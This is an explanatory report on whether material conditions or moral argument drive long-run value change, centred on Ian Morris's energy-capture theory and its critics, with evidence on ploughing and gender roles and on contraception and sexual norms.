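# Material Conditions and Moral Argument as Causes of Historical Value Change

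## What is being explained, and by what

Historical value change is a long-run shift in what people in a society consider right, fair or worth wanting. Over the last three centuries, much of the world went from accepting slavery, rank by birth and the subjection of women to rejecting them, at least in principle. Scholars disagree about why. Some emphasize material conditions such as energy, technology and physical security, while others emphasize the people who argued against the old practices and those who came to agree with them.

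The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris opens *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) with a clash between two sets of values. In 1982 he joined a dig at Assiros, a farming village in northern Greece. One evening an old man, Mr. George, rode past the dig house on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a bulging sack. A student asked him why she wasn't riding, and he answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris allows that Mr. George may have been joking at the foreigners' expense, but his wife was still carrying the sack. The arrangement seemed to need no defence in Assiros, though people back in Birmingham would have thought the husband selfish.

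Over a longer period, the reversals are larger and do not all go in the same direction. Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *#134*, a podcast interview with Morris, say that a thousand years ago most farming societies thought slavery natural and expected women to obey their husbands, whereas ten thousand years ago most hunter-gatherer groups restrained overbearing men. If that is right, people lost a good deal of equality before they regained some, and an explanation has to cover both the loss and the recovery.

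The material explanation is that people came to believe in whatever worked under their circumstances. In Morris's version, each way of capturing energy favours certain forms of society, which in turn reward certain values. The rival explanation is that people heard reasons against what they were doing, found them good and changed their minds.

In this report, values are what people in a society hold to be right, fair or worth wanting, as shown in what they say, enforce and do. Calling something a value does not imply that it is correct or incorrect. Material conditions are how a society gets its energy and goods, what technology it has, how secure its people are, and how these factors reward or penalise conduct. A moral argument is a reason that one person offers another for judging a practice right or wrong. Threats, payments and the example of a successful neighbour do not count as moral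 arguments. The influence of a neighbour's example can be hard to separate from that of moral argument, since a government that frees its serfs after losing a war to a country without serfs may justify the change by appealing to human dignity.

### The dispute before Morris

Adam Smith taught an early version of the material account at Glasgow in the 1760s. His four-stages theory, as AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith and Stadial Theory* recounts, held that mankind passes through "four distinct states": the ages of hunters, shepherds, agriculture and commerce. Smith had his students imagine ten or twelve people settling on an uninhabited island. They hunt until their numbers outgrow the game, then tame animals. When they outgrow the herds, they till the land, and eventually they specialise and trade. Attitudes to property change along the way, without anyone having to refute the earlier ones. Smith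 said that hunters own almost nothing and treat theft as a minor matter, whereas the Tartars, who lived off their herds, punished it with death.

In *The Origin of the Distinction of Ranks*, Smith's pupil John Millar (2006; first published 1771) applied the scheme to the authority of husbands, fathers, masters and rulers. Millar thought that people who struggle to eat have narrow concerns, and that as life gets easier they are "more at liberty to cultivate the feelings of humanity". He thought commerce also spreads ideas of liberty, because ordinary people who can live well by their own work have little need to court their superiors. He doubted the stories that credited a nation's character to one great lawgiver, such as Lycurgus at Sparta or Solon at Athens. Lawgivers had grown up under the existing customs and would mostly prefer them, and those who succeeded had probably fitted their laws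 to what people already thought. He compared an individual to a single throw of a die, which can come up anything, and a nation to a great many dice thrown together, whose total hardly varies. But he allowed that accidents can speed up or delay a nation's progress, and that old manners can outlive the conditions that formed them.

Karl Marx put the case more sharply in the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. To produce what they live on, people enter into "relations of production", roughly who owns what and who works for whom, and these relations suit the productive forces of the time. Together, the relations form the economic structure, or base. A superstructure of law and politics rests on this base, and people's ways of thinking correspond to the base too. Marx explained change by conflict, rather than by population pressing on the food supply, as Smith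 had. The productive forces outgrow the property relations, which turn into "fetters", a period of revolution begins, and the superstructure changes sooner or later. Marx expressly rejected the idea that law and politics could be understood through a general development of the human mind. Argument still has a place in his scheme, because people become aware of the conflict and fight it out in legal, religious and philosophical terms. But he thought historians should not judge an age by how people at the time understood it, just as one would not judge a man by his opinion of himself.

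The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, accepted much of this. He wrote that interests directly govern what people do, though he counted "ideal" interests, such as the wish for salvation, alongside material ones. But ideas give people a picture of the world, and he thought these pictures had often acted "like switchmen", the railway workers who set the points, by determining the direction in which interests push people. His example was redemption. People who suffer want rescue, but those who expect a messianic kingdom will look for a new political order, while those who believe in a cycle of rebirths will look for a way out of it. Weber accepted that the social position of a religion's leading followers shaped its teaching, but insisted that influence also ran the other way. He was writing about religion and said only that ideas "often" had this effect, without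 measuring it, so his account explains how ideas could have contributed to something like the end of slavery but doesn't show that they did.

### Changed minds and their causes

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one. The first is what changed people's minds, which might have been a sermon, a rise in wages, or a law that people first obeyed and later approved of. The second is why the change came when and where it did, rather than two centuries earlier or in another country. The third is whether the new values are better than the old ones.

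Answers to the historical questions do not settle the moral one. Morris suggests that if energy capture determines values, philosophers who look for a single perfect system of values are perhaps wasting their time. That conclusion needs a further premise. Merchants and tax collectors may have learned arithmetic because it was profitable, but their sums are still correct. With arithmetic, though, wrong answers tend to cost money, so the incentive favours correct ones. If people would have come to approve of whatever was profitable, cruel or kind, then their present approval of equality is weak evidence in its favour.

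Something that stays the same cannot by itself explain a change. Millar applied this test to theories of climate. The Spartans of his day had the same climate as the ancient Spartans but quite different manners, so climate could not account for the difference. Likewise, if a moral argument had circulated for centuries before it won acceptance, its content alone cannot explain why it did so when it did.

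A proximate cause is the immediate process that produces a change, and an ultimate cause is the deeper condition that sets that process going. Suppose a commuter sells her car after a colleague shows her what it costs to run, and the colleague did the sum only because the price of petrol had doubled. The conversation is the proximate cause of the sale, and the price rise is the ultimate cause. Both explanations are true, and the colleague still matters because without the conversation the commuter might have gone on driving for years. But in a large office somebody else would probably have done the sum. Much of the disagreement about moral reformers is over whether they were replaceable in this way.

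The modern form of the distinction comes from biology. Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. A biologist studying how the bird works might cite the effect of day length on its hormones. A biologist studying how the species came to migrate would answer that an insect eater would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Mayr called the first kind of cause proximate and the second ultimate, and thought many heated disputes in biology had arisen because one side was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones.

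Some of the dispute about values can be resolved in the same way. When Wiblin and Harris interviewed Morris, Wiblin offered a rival theory: fossil fuels gave people the leisure to learn and reflect, and made it easier for them to do what they concluded was right. Morris replied that this was his own theory with a different proximate cause. He put more weight on competition, but said that nobody could yet show what the mechanism was. The difference still matters, because two theories with the same ultimate cause can lead to opposite forecasts. If reflection caused the change, values could keep changing for as long as people stay rich and free to talk, but if competition caused it, the change might stop when the competition stops, however rich everyone is.

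Causes can also run in a circle. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, argue that Mayr's warbler was an unusually simple case, because migrating birds do not alter the seasons. Peacocks are a harder case, because their tails evolved through peahens' preference for them, and that preference evolved along with the tails. Human culture can also change the conditions that act on it, as when farmers created breeding grounds for mosquitoes and so exposed themselves to more malaria. Value change seems closer to the peacock case. If a public comes to believe in schooling for girls, a generation later it will have a different workforce and probably smaller families, both of which are material conditions. So calling a cause "ultimate" does not mean that it is more important or that the chain of causes began with it.

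### How conditions could change values

A material account still has to explain how conditions affect what people believe. One way is selection among groups, which does not require anyone to change their mind. Groups with some values grow, conquer or attract imitators, while groups with other values shrink. The spread of farming seems to have worked partly like this. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that farmers had so many more children than foragers that only 10 to 20% of the DNA of people in the British Isles now comes from the people who lived there before farming.

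Incentives work on individuals within their own lifetimes. In Morris's example, a seventeenth-century English nobleman who was insulted drew his rapier, because letting the insult pass would lose him the respect of everyone he knew. A Stanford professor insulted by a student gives a witty reply instead, because he would lose everything if he stabbed the student. This explains conduct better than it explains values. A man who avoids duels for fear of being hanged may still think duelling honourable, so the account must also explain how people come to believe in what they already find it prudent to do.

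Upbringing could supply that step. Children who grow up in safety, or in a household where nobody draws a sword, may adopt values their parents never held. Millar's modern editor quotes the philosopher David Hume's explanation that people are "more susceptible of all impressions during infancy" and tend to keep those impressions for life. If values change this way, they change mainly as the old die and the young replace them, so they lag behind conditions by decades. Incentives should change values faster, and values should change back when the rewards do. Selection will usually be the slowest of the three, unless conquest speeds it up.

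A separate question is how strongly material conditions constrain values. A strong determinist holds that conditions fix a society's values, so that anyone who knew the conditions could infer the values. The weaker claim is that conditions make some choices harder and rule others out, and that people choose among the rest. The best-known materialists have moved between the two claims. Marx wrote that the mode of production "conditions" intellectual life, and in the next sentence that social existence "determines" consciousness. Morris wrote in his book that ways of capturing energy have "dictated" forms of society. Seven years later, when Wiblin and Harris asked him about it, he said that energy flows do "absolutely not" determine what kind of society people have, and only set the advantages and disadvantages of their decisions. He cited Athens and Sparta, both farming societies, which differed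 widely in their politics and in how men and women lived.

The example of Athens and Sparta is enough to refute the strong claim, at least for values at that level of detail. The weaker claim is far more believable but also much harder to test, because if a society with the "wrong" values is doing well, a defender can always answer that the penalty has yet to arrive. To be useful, the claim needs some estimate of how wide the limits are and how soon a society suffers for crossing them. Within those limits, the ideas that Weber compared to switchmen, and moral arguments generally, could have a real effect on values.

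The size of that space bears on the risk of lock-in, in which a set of values or institutions keeps control for a very long time and is hard to change. Advanced AI could end scarcity, or let the people who control it hold material conditions constant. In either case, the pressures that materialists credit with past moral change might fade. If those pressures caused most of that change, a future under human control could keep its moral mistakes indefinitely. Such a future might stay open to correction if arguments were the main cause, as long as people could still make them and be heard.

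## Energy sources and selection among societies

Ian Morris argues that over the last twenty thousand years people have lived by three broad systems of values, one after another, each suited to a way of getting energy: hunting and gathering, farming, or burning fossil fuels. He compares only attitudes to violence and to hierarchy in politics, wealth and gender, because he thinks whole value systems are too shapeless to compare in a short book. The three systems are ideal types, simplified models that no actual society matches exactly.

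Energy capture is the energy a society takes from its environment as food, fuel and raw materials, measured per person per day. A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day to live, and anything beyond that goes into cooking, heating, clothes, buildings, animals and machines. The table gives Morris's estimates alongside the attitudes he considers typical. The energy figures and most of the attitudes come from a detailed summary of the book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

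| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture per person per day | up to about 5,000 kcal | up to about 30,000 kcal | about 230,000 kcal (the West, 1970s) |
| Share of people who die by violence | about 10% | about 5% | 1–2% over the twentieth century, about 0.7% when he wrote |
| Political hierarchy | bad | good | bad |
| Inequality of wealth | bad | good | tolerable within limits |
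| Male authority over women | tolerable | good | bad |
| Violence | acceptable in some disputes | less acceptable, except from rulers | bad |

Approval of violence falls at each step from foraging to farming to modern societies, but approval of hierarchy rises with farming and then falls. Farmers are therefore the outliers on hierarchy, and an office worker today would agree more about politics with a forager than with a medieval peasant. However, foragers tolerate more male authority and less wealth inequality than the office worker would.

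Foragers move often and live in small groups. According to IEET, they may belong to a tribe of up to about 500 people, but most spend their days with two to eight close relatives. A hunter cannot store a large kill, so he loses little by sharing the meat and can expect a share of somebody else's later. Anyone who feels exploited can leave and camp elsewhere. If a man starts giving orders, the others mock him, criticize him bluntly, and in extreme cases drive him out. The Gini coefficient of wealth, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, averages about 0.25 among foragers. Men usually lead, perhaps because they supply meat and protection, but foragers worry much less than farmers do about virginity and fidelity.

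Morris estimates that one forager in ten died by violence, but older studies described some of these groups as gentle. He argues that anthropologists could easily have missed the killings. In a band of a dozen people, a 10% rate of violent death means about one killing every twenty-five years, and anthropologists rarely stay for even twenty-five months.

Farming kept people in one place and fed many more of them. It also created work that foragers never had to organise, such as digging irrigation channels and building ports. People could have organised this work in many ways, but the arrangement that won almost everywhere was rule by a king, often one whose subjects believed he was a god. Morris calls the moral theory behind this arrangement the Old Deal. It held that some people have a duty to command and others to obey, and that all goes well if everyone keeps to their part. The average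 Gini coefficient among farmers was about 0.48. Farmers thought it fair to treat people differently because they thought people were different. Even rebels usually complained that the king had broken the Old Deal, and wanted a better king.

Morris also finds practical reasons for farmers' approval of slavery and male authority. Landowners needed many workers, but families with their own land preferred to work it, and farms seldom earned enough to pay wages that would attract them. So landowners used force, and even Aristotle came to think slavery natural. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that women averaged a little over four live births among foragers and nearly seven under intensive farming. Grain needs threshing and grinding, and a permanent house needs far more cleaning than a camp. Somebody had to stay at home with the babies, and men with land to leave cared a great deal that their heirs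 were their own children.

Morris's claim that forced labour is "functionally necessary" to farming societies above a fairly low level of energy capture is open to dispute. In *Fueling Value Change*, a review of Morris's book, Ranalli (2016) objects that not every farming society practised slavery. Ranalli adds that a landowner has reason to employ fewer people if an extra worker adds little to the harvest, and concludes that slavery is fundamentally a relation of power. The first objection is the stronger one, since farming societies without slavery are hard to reconcile with the claim that forced labour is necessary. The second is weaker because an owner can still profit from a slave who produces little, provided the slave costs less to keep than he produces.

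Coal, and later oil, changed many of these incentives. Morris thinks industrial economies do best when any capable person can take any job and buy any product, so distinctions of birth, religion and sex get in the way. Machines made muscle less important, contraception gave couples control over how many children they had, and wages rose enough to attract free workers, which in his view helped to end forced labour. He thinks some inequality of wealth is still useful, because an industrial economy needs entrepreneurs who expect to get rich as well as customers with money to spend. He puts the most sustainable Gini coefficient for such societies between 0.25 and 0.35.

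### From household decisions to shared values

In Morris's account, farming spread without anyone having to foresee the result. As families in the Jordan Valley grew, some ten thousand years ago, each had to choose several times a year between working harder at tending plants and animals and going hungry. A family that weeded, watered and fenced a patch of wild wheat removed it from the common stock, so everyone else got a little less from hunting and gathering. The next family then had a stronger reason to do the same, whatever it thought of farming. A forager could refuse to farm all her life, but refusing would become harder each year.

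Farmers had more children than foragers, filled their own land and moved onto their neighbours'. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that foragers could retreat until there was nowhere left to go. They could also fight, usually heavily outnumbered, marry into farming families, or gradually take up cultivation over thousands of years. As settlements grew, people tried different ways of running them. Groups whose values were poorly suited to the new conditions shrank, lost wars or copied their neighbours, and people who grew up under the successful arrangements came to think them right.

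Selection requires a variety of values, and Ranalli objects that Morris never explains where that variety comes from, such as how hierarchical values appear among people who ridicule anyone giving orders. Ranalli suggests that humans have inherited both a drive to dominate and a tendency to resist domination, so both kinds of value keep recurring in every sort of society. Moral argument could be another source of variety. Reformers would then matter even if competition determined which of their ideas lasted, because they would supply some of the ideas that competition spreads.

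On Morris's view, a society's energy source makes some choices more advantageous than others but does not determine what people choose. A society can therefore keep values unsuited to its energy source for as long as it can withstand the disadvantages, which depends on how strongly rival societies compete with it.

### How fast selection can work

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how hard they would have to press. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from historical data. Suppose that 1 society in 100 holds some value, such as reverence for kings, and that the value eventually spreads to 99 in 100. The odds, meaning the number of societies with the value divided by the number without it, go from 1/99 to 99, which is a rise of 99 × 99 = 9,801 times. Suppose also that in each generation the societies with the value multiply 1 + s times as fast as the others, whether by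 growing and splitting or by conquest. The number of generations needed, n, is then given by

(1 + s)ⁿ = 9,801.

With a 20% advantage in each generation (s = 0.2), the spread takes about 50 generations, or about 1,250 years at 25 years per generation. With a 5% advantage, it takes nearly 190 generations, or about 4,700 years. With a 1% advantage, it takes more than 900 generations, or about 23,000 years, far longer than people have farmed.

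Farming took thousands of years to spread, so a fairly modest advantage in growth could have been enough to spread farming values too. But the last 200 years span only eight generations. For new values to spread this way in that time, societies that held them would have to multiply more than three times as fast as the rest in every generation. The difference in births that Morris reports between farmers and foragers would make farmers multiply less than 1.8 times as fast, even if the same share of children survived in both groups. Birth rates don't provide the needed advantage today either, since rich industrial countries have smaller families than poor agricultural ones.

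The replacement of some societies by others can account for the farming transition but not for the modern one, which must have involved a quicker process. Conquest could in principle speed up replacement, and industrial states did conquer much of the world, but most people in Britain, Sweden or Japan today descend from people in the same country who accepted rank by birth. Members of those societies changed their minds or raised children who thought differently. They may have imitated more successful neighbours or responded to incentives within their own society.

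Robert Wiblin put a similar objection to Morris in their interview (Wiblin and Harris). Wiblin granted that selection could explain the values of foragers and farmers, but thought the pressure was weaker now that countries fight fewer wars. If Australia barred women from working, it would become poorer, but nobody would necessarily invade it or force it to change. He also pointed out that 200 years is a short time for a gradual process to finish. Morris did not broadly agree, saying "the short answer for this one would be no."

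Morris's longer answer was that competition need not be violent. A rabbit that stands and fights a fox has chosen the wrong way to compete, and a government that bombed a trade rival would make the same sort of mistake. Wiblin then restated this view, saying that the modern world makes the disadvantages of unsuitable values so obvious, to countries and to individuals, that most people eventually adopt better-suited ones. Morris agreed. That position is reasonable, but it explains value change by people noticing and adopting what works elsewhere rather than by selection among societies.

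In a later paper, *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) contrasts cultural with biological evolution to explain why selection among societies could be fast. Genes come only from parents and vary by random mutation, whereas people produce new behaviour by making decisions and can pick up ideas from anyone. Selection can also act on cultures at many levels, up to groups of billions, as long as the benefits of cooperation at the larger scale outweigh the losses at the smaller one.

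But imitators must first decide which of a neighbour's habits made it successful. According to Morris, some of the English explained their growing lead over the rest of Europe by God's favour. Others credited a constitution that let Parliament decide on funding, which led people to ask whether a wider franchise would work better still. Only the second explanation gave other countries something to copy, and its supporters still had to convince people who had drawn a different lesson from the same success.

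Twentieth-century governments took opposite approaches to running an industrial society. Some gave many people rights and a say in decisions, while the Nazis and Soviets concentrated power at the top. Morris takes the outcome of the contests between them as a sign that the liberal form lasts better. He may be right, but there were only a handful of these contests, and the Soviet Union fought on the winning side in the largest, the Second World War.

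### Replies to Morris

Morris developed the book from lectures he gave at Princeton in 2012, and printed four replies in it along with his answers. Pitetti (2017), in a largely hostile review, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports that one respondent, the classicist Richard Seaford, objected to the assumption that competition and the pursuit of efficiency drive cultural change in every period. Seaford thought Morris had mistaken the outlook of modern capitalism for a law of history, and that the argument was "closer to the ideas of our ruling class" than to what the age needs.

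Morris answered Seaford that farmers are canny people, and that he could not believe a small elite had fooled them for ten thousand years. He concluded that they held farming values out of common sense, which he defines as the ability to learn from experience. He has some evidence that they were sincere. European reformers who went into the countryside in the eighteenth century were often astonished to find that peasants thought it right for a few people to be rich and strong. But a peasant whose neighbour was flogged for insolence has also learned from experience, and may bring up his children to respect their betters. One would expect peasants to believe sincerely in hierarchy whether it served them or served lords who punished doubters, so evidence of their beliefs cannot separate the two explanations. Evidence about how lords treated dissent might help to separate them.

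Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, objected to measuring values at all. He found "a certain blandness" in Morris's picture, which gave little sense of what living in any of these societies was like. Morris replied that all scholarship simplifies, and that how much it should simplify depends on the problem. He had said at the start of the book that he was trying to explain people's actions by finding their causes, not to understand what those actions or their lives meant to them. Much of Spence's complaint is therefore that Morris did not write a different kind of book. Pitetti makes a more damaging criticism, that the three ideal types hide more than they reveal. If a category covers nearly everyone who lived in the ten thousand years before 1800, an average for it may describe hardly anyone, and a cause that explains the average may not explain much else.

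The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values a society holds from those it ought to hold. In her reply, *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), she proposed a rival history in which farming let some people amass power and property, and ideologies then arose that distorted people's moral views. On her account, people are only now beginning to overcome the distortion, with science and widespread literacy. Morris rejected Korsgaard's distinction. He recognises values that biological evolution has given to all humans and the forms these take in particular societies, but no further set of real moral values behind them. He called it "an odd activity" to imagine people free from the demands of capturing energy and then ask what they would value.

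A value may help a society survive without being good for the people in it, and Ranalli points out that Morris confuses the two in his answer. Morris invokes the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society is one people would accept without knowing their place in it, and argues that by this test farmers should choose hierarchy. Ranalli replies that a society like ancient Rome's may well last for centuries, but that this is little comfort to its slaves. Someone who had to live in a farming society without knowing their place might prefer the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect.

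Korsgaard's history explains part of the table quite well. If farming distorted people's views, foragers and modern people should agree with each other against farmers, as they do about kings. Her account explains less well why foragers tolerate violence and allow men authority, since both long predate the estates and palaces she blames. Literacy also spread along with energy use. Morris himself dates mass literacy, with half the population able to read a simple sentence, to the age of fossil fuels, so we cannot tell from the broad course of history which of the two changed people's minds.

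The novelist Margaret Atwood asked about a group Morris had left out, the peoples who herded animals on horseback and may have been the first to wage large-scale war. Ranalli adds that they prized toughness, loyalty and honour, and that they set themselves up as ruling classes over farmers in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia. Many farming societies therefore had at least two sets of values, with the rulers much keener on violence than the ruled. Morris acknowledges the omission but plays down the herders' importance. The omission is surprising because Adam Smith and John Millar had treated herding as a separate stage of society. Atwood also considered what would happen to values if civilisation collapsed. She and Morris are closer on this, since one of his forecasts is a collapse in which energy use plummets and people return to older values.

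### Energy or organisation

The estimates of energy capture are rough. The geoscientist Earl Cook published the first long series in 1971, running from about 2,000 kilocalories a day for the early human species *Homo habilis* to 230,000 for North Americans of his own time, but he gave no sources. Morris compiled his own figures for the last sixteen thousand years and repeatedly got numbers close to Cook's. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow dismissed attempts to measure ancient incomes or inequality, Morris's in particular, as "a bit silly". Their objection weakens the energy figures less than the Gini coefficients, because the three kinds of society would still differ widely in energy capture even if every estimate were wrong by a factor of two.

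A harder problem is whether the quantity of energy has much effect on values. Ranalli thinks energy affects values only through the way people organise their work and government, so it is better to study that organisation. His main evidence is Athens and Venice, which both had rather modern values for their time. Morris explains those values by the extra energy the two cities obtained through trade, but Ranalli asks how Egyptian potash or eastern spices could have made anyone more egalitarian. A trading city gives people room to rise by their own efforts and needs laws that its citizens can rely on, and he thinks this would explain its values however much energy it used. Seaford makes a similar objection, insisting that Athens is a counterexample to the model and not just a qualification of it. Morris can answer that Athens is less of an exception than it looks, because its democracy excluded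 women and slaves, but this does not show that energy caused the ways in which Athens was exceptional.

Farming societies also differ from one another in ways that the type of energy cannot explain. Morris told Wiblin and Harris about parts of Africa where land is plentiful and people are few. Farmers there dig with hoes, which takes less strength than heavier methods, and women do nearly half the field work. Intensive farmers elsewhere also rely on domesticated plants but keep women mostly indoors. Foragers vary too. In IEET's summary, the exceptions to their usual equality of wealth include groups on the Pacific coast of North America, where wild food was abundant. Within each group, farmers or foragers, the energy source is the same, and the differences follow how people work and what they can accumulate.

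Fossil fuels also differ from one another. Pitetti contrasts Morris with the political theorist Timothy Mitchell, who examines in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) how the building of particular coal mines, oil wells and pipelines affected the struggles between owners and workers. Two countries could burn the same number of kilocalories per person and differ greatly in how much power their workers had.

Morris could reply that energy still limits the forms of organisation people can choose, since nobody could have run a welfare state on 5,000 kilocalories a day. That seems right, and it makes energy a condition for modern values, while organisation explains much of the variation. If the amount of energy were decisive, values should be fairly safe as long as energy stayed abundant. But if organisation matters more, a change in who does the work, or in whose cooperation rulers need, could alter values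 even if the energy supply stayed the same. Ranalli draws the hopeful conclusion that a world powered by nuclear or renewable energy could keep its modern values, provided it kept a modern form of society.

### What the evidence can bear

For most of the past, nobody recorded what ordinary people valued. As IEET explains, Morris has three sources on foragers: archaeology, which seldom reveals beliefs; ancient writers, who were biased; and modern ethnography, which he thinks is the best. But the foragers whom anthropologists have visited mostly lived on land that farmers did not want, and had long been in contact with farmers and states. Their equality might reflect poor land or outside pressure as much as foraging itself. Foragers on richer land, who offer a way to test this, tend to be less equal.

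The evidence about violence comes partly from bones. Wiblin told Morris that forensic archaeologists disagree about whether injuries on old skeletons show how people died, and that the bodies archaeologists find may include too many warriors. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that the remedy is to use the same measure in every period, such as counting only clearly fatal skull injuries. A method that misses the same share of killings in every period can still show a decline, but it cannot establish that the forager rate was 10%.

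Peasants left few written records because few could write. Morris estimates that only about one person in ten had basic literacy even in classical Athens, and for the outlook of ordinary farmers he relies heavily on anthropologists who visited villages in the twentieth century, when the world already ran on oil. When Morris went to Kenya, he and his companion meant to do without servants, but they could not cope and hired local women to fetch water and cook. He took this as proof that living in a farming society had pushed him towards farming values. Pitetti objects that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England and supplies it with resources. The objection applies equally to Mr. George, the old man on the donkey, who lived in Greece in 1982. If an anthropologist may class anyone with hierarchical views as a farmer whose values have not yet adapted to fossil fuels, no living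 person's views can count as evidence against the theory.

Morris expects most other sets of values to follow the same three-part pattern, and he invites critics to look for exceptions, which he accepts would count against his theory. Ranalli proposes two, security and autonomy, which he thinks people have wanted under every energy system while trading one against the other. Ranalli offers no measurements, and Morris could answer that the terms of this trade have changed as his theory predicts. Still, it would be possible to compare how people have traded security against autonomy under different energy systems, and this would test the theory better than more examples of equality and hierarchy.

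The best evidence for Morris is that people took up farming independently in several parts of the world, and that peasants in places with little or no contact came to similar views about rank, obedience and the duties of wives. Neither coincidence nor the influence of any single philosopher or prophet explains this well. Fossil fuels offer no such comparison, because the industrial revolution began only once, in north-western Europe, and its methods, armies and political arguments spread around the world together. Historians therefore cannot check whether people who industrialised without hearing those arguments would have come to the same values.

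## Incentives, technology and security within a society

If selection among societies was too slow to produce modern values, people must have come to them in some other way, perhaps after a change in their tools, the risks they faced or how safe they were growing up. Work, sex and marriage are good subjects for studying this because surveys have tracked attitudes to them for decades, and because a tool as simple as a plough or a condom can change what a person gains or loses by an act.

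### The plough and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup traced beliefs about women's place to whether people's ancestors had farmed with hoes, like the African farmers Morris mentioned, or with ploughs. Ploughing takes more strength than hoeing, which gives men an advantage, and it leaves less weeding, which women and children usually did. A woman can put down a hoe at any moment to tend a toddler, but she cannot safely mind one while driving an ox. So in ploughing societies men worked the fields while women worked at home, and in time people came to think this was how things ought to be.

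Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested Boserup's idea with records of 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. They noted which groups had used the plough, then matched the groups to the languages people speak today to estimate what share of each country's population descends from plough users. The records support the first step of Boserup's argument. On a five-point scale from farm work done only by men to farm work done only by women, ploughing societies score almost a point closer to the men-only end than others with similar land, animals and political organisation.

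The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between a country where everyone descends from plough users and one where nobody does. The simple comparison adjusts for income and several features of the ancestors' societies.

| | Average across countries | Simple comparison | Estimate from crop suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force | 51% | −12 | −22 |
| Firms with a woman among the owners | 35% | −15 | −17 |
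| Seats in parliament held by women | 12% | −5 | −6 |

Attitudes differ in the same direction. People in districts with a full plough heritage are 19 percentage points more likely to agree that men should come before women when jobs are scarce. The gap falls to 10 points when only districts within the same country are compared. But ploughing accounts for 6% of the variation in women's employment between countries, so other factors must matter a great deal too.

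A simple comparison cannot rule out that societies which already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues therefore used the cereals that the ancestors' land could support as an instrument, meaning something that affected whether people ploughed but had no other influence on their views about women. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, because farmers have to prepare a lot of ground for them in a short time. Both groups of crops yield about as much food and have been grown for about as long. Soil and climate determine which of them will grow, regardless of what the inhabitants think of women. The estimates from this method, shown in the last column, are larger than the simple ones. This may be because the more advanced societies of the past tended to adopt the plough and also tend to be rich today, which would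 mask part of the plough's effect in the simple comparison.

The instrument looks doubtful for women's employment, however. Female employment is about 19 percentage points higher where land suits sorghum and millet, yet such land barely predicts whether people used the plough. If these crops mattered only through ploughing, their link with employment should be close to zero, so something else about the land probably affects women's work. The results for firm ownership and parliament do not have this problem. Separate evidence on employment comes from censuses in eight countries, where women from ploughing groups are on average 4 percentage points less likely to work than other women in the same district. Mongolia and the Philippines show no such gap. This makes sense in Mongolia, where even the ploughing groups lived mainly off their herds, but it remains unexplained in the Philippines.

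Among the daughters of immigrants to the United States, those whose parents came from countries with a history of plough farming are 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Among the children of immigrants in Europe, those with a plough heritage are 7 to 9 points more likely to say that men should come first when jobs are scarce. These people live under the same laws and look for work in the same markets as their neighbours, so the difference probably comes from what their parents taught them. Alesina and colleagues infer that beliefs handed down in families may account for 35 to 50% of the plough's total effect, and laws, industries and other outside conditions for the rest. However, immigrants are not a random sample of their home country's population, and many settle among compatriots who can keep up the old customs. The European effect also shrinks by about half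 without adjusting for the income of the parents' country.

Even half the effect would be remarkable, since the incentive that produced these beliefs disappeared generations ago. Alesina and colleagues explain why the beliefs lasted by treating values as rules of thumb. Deciding what women and men should do in each new situation takes effort, so people rely on a general belief, which can last a long time if nobody re-examines it. Laws on inheritance or parental leave may also come to reflect the belief and reinforce it. Any theory that values follow rewards must therefore allow for very long lags, and the fact that people still hold a value does not show that it serves a purpose today.

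### Contraception and shame

Attitudes to sex before marriage changed much faster. In 1900 only 6% of American women had had sex before marriage by the age of 19, and a century later about 75% had. Approval lagged behind behaviour. In 1968 about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15% of women thought it acceptable. By 1983 the figures were 73% and 45%. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014), the source of these figures, attributes the change to contraception. It estimates that a sexually active teenager's chance of becoming pregnant within a year fell from 72% in 1900 to 28% in 2002. This estimate includes teenagers who used no contraception.

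In their model, a young woman compares what she would enjoy about a sexual relationship with what she expects it to cost. The cost arises only if she becomes pregnant, so it is

expected cost = p × (C + S − F),

where p is the chance of pregnancy, C is the damage a birth would do to her earnings and marriage prospects, S is the shame her parents have taught her to feel, and F is the relief from shame that comes of having friends who behave in the same way. She goes ahead if the enjoyment is worth more to her than this.

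Suppose, as an illustration, that a birth would reduce a woman's wellbeing by 100 units through lost prospects and by 50 through shame, leaving out any effect of her friends. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues put the chance of pregnancy over the teenage years at 45% for 1900 and 20% for 2000. The expected loss from sex is then 0.45 × 150 = 67.5 units in 1900 and 0.20 × 150 = 30 units in 2000. A woman who values the relationship at 40 units would abstain in 1900 but not in 2000, even with the same upbringing.

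Her upbringing would probably change too, because her parents weigh the time and effort of teaching shame against how much it protects her prospects. Suppose they could instil another 10 units of shame. At the 1900 risk of pregnancy, this adds 4.5 units to the expected shame from sex, but at the 2000 risk it adds only 2, so fewer daughters would change their minds. Each daughter who did would also have been less likely to become pregnant anyway. Because the chance of pregnancy counts twice, the benefit of the lesson falls to (0.20/0.45)², or about a fifth of what it was, provided that the number of daughters close to changing their minds stays the same.

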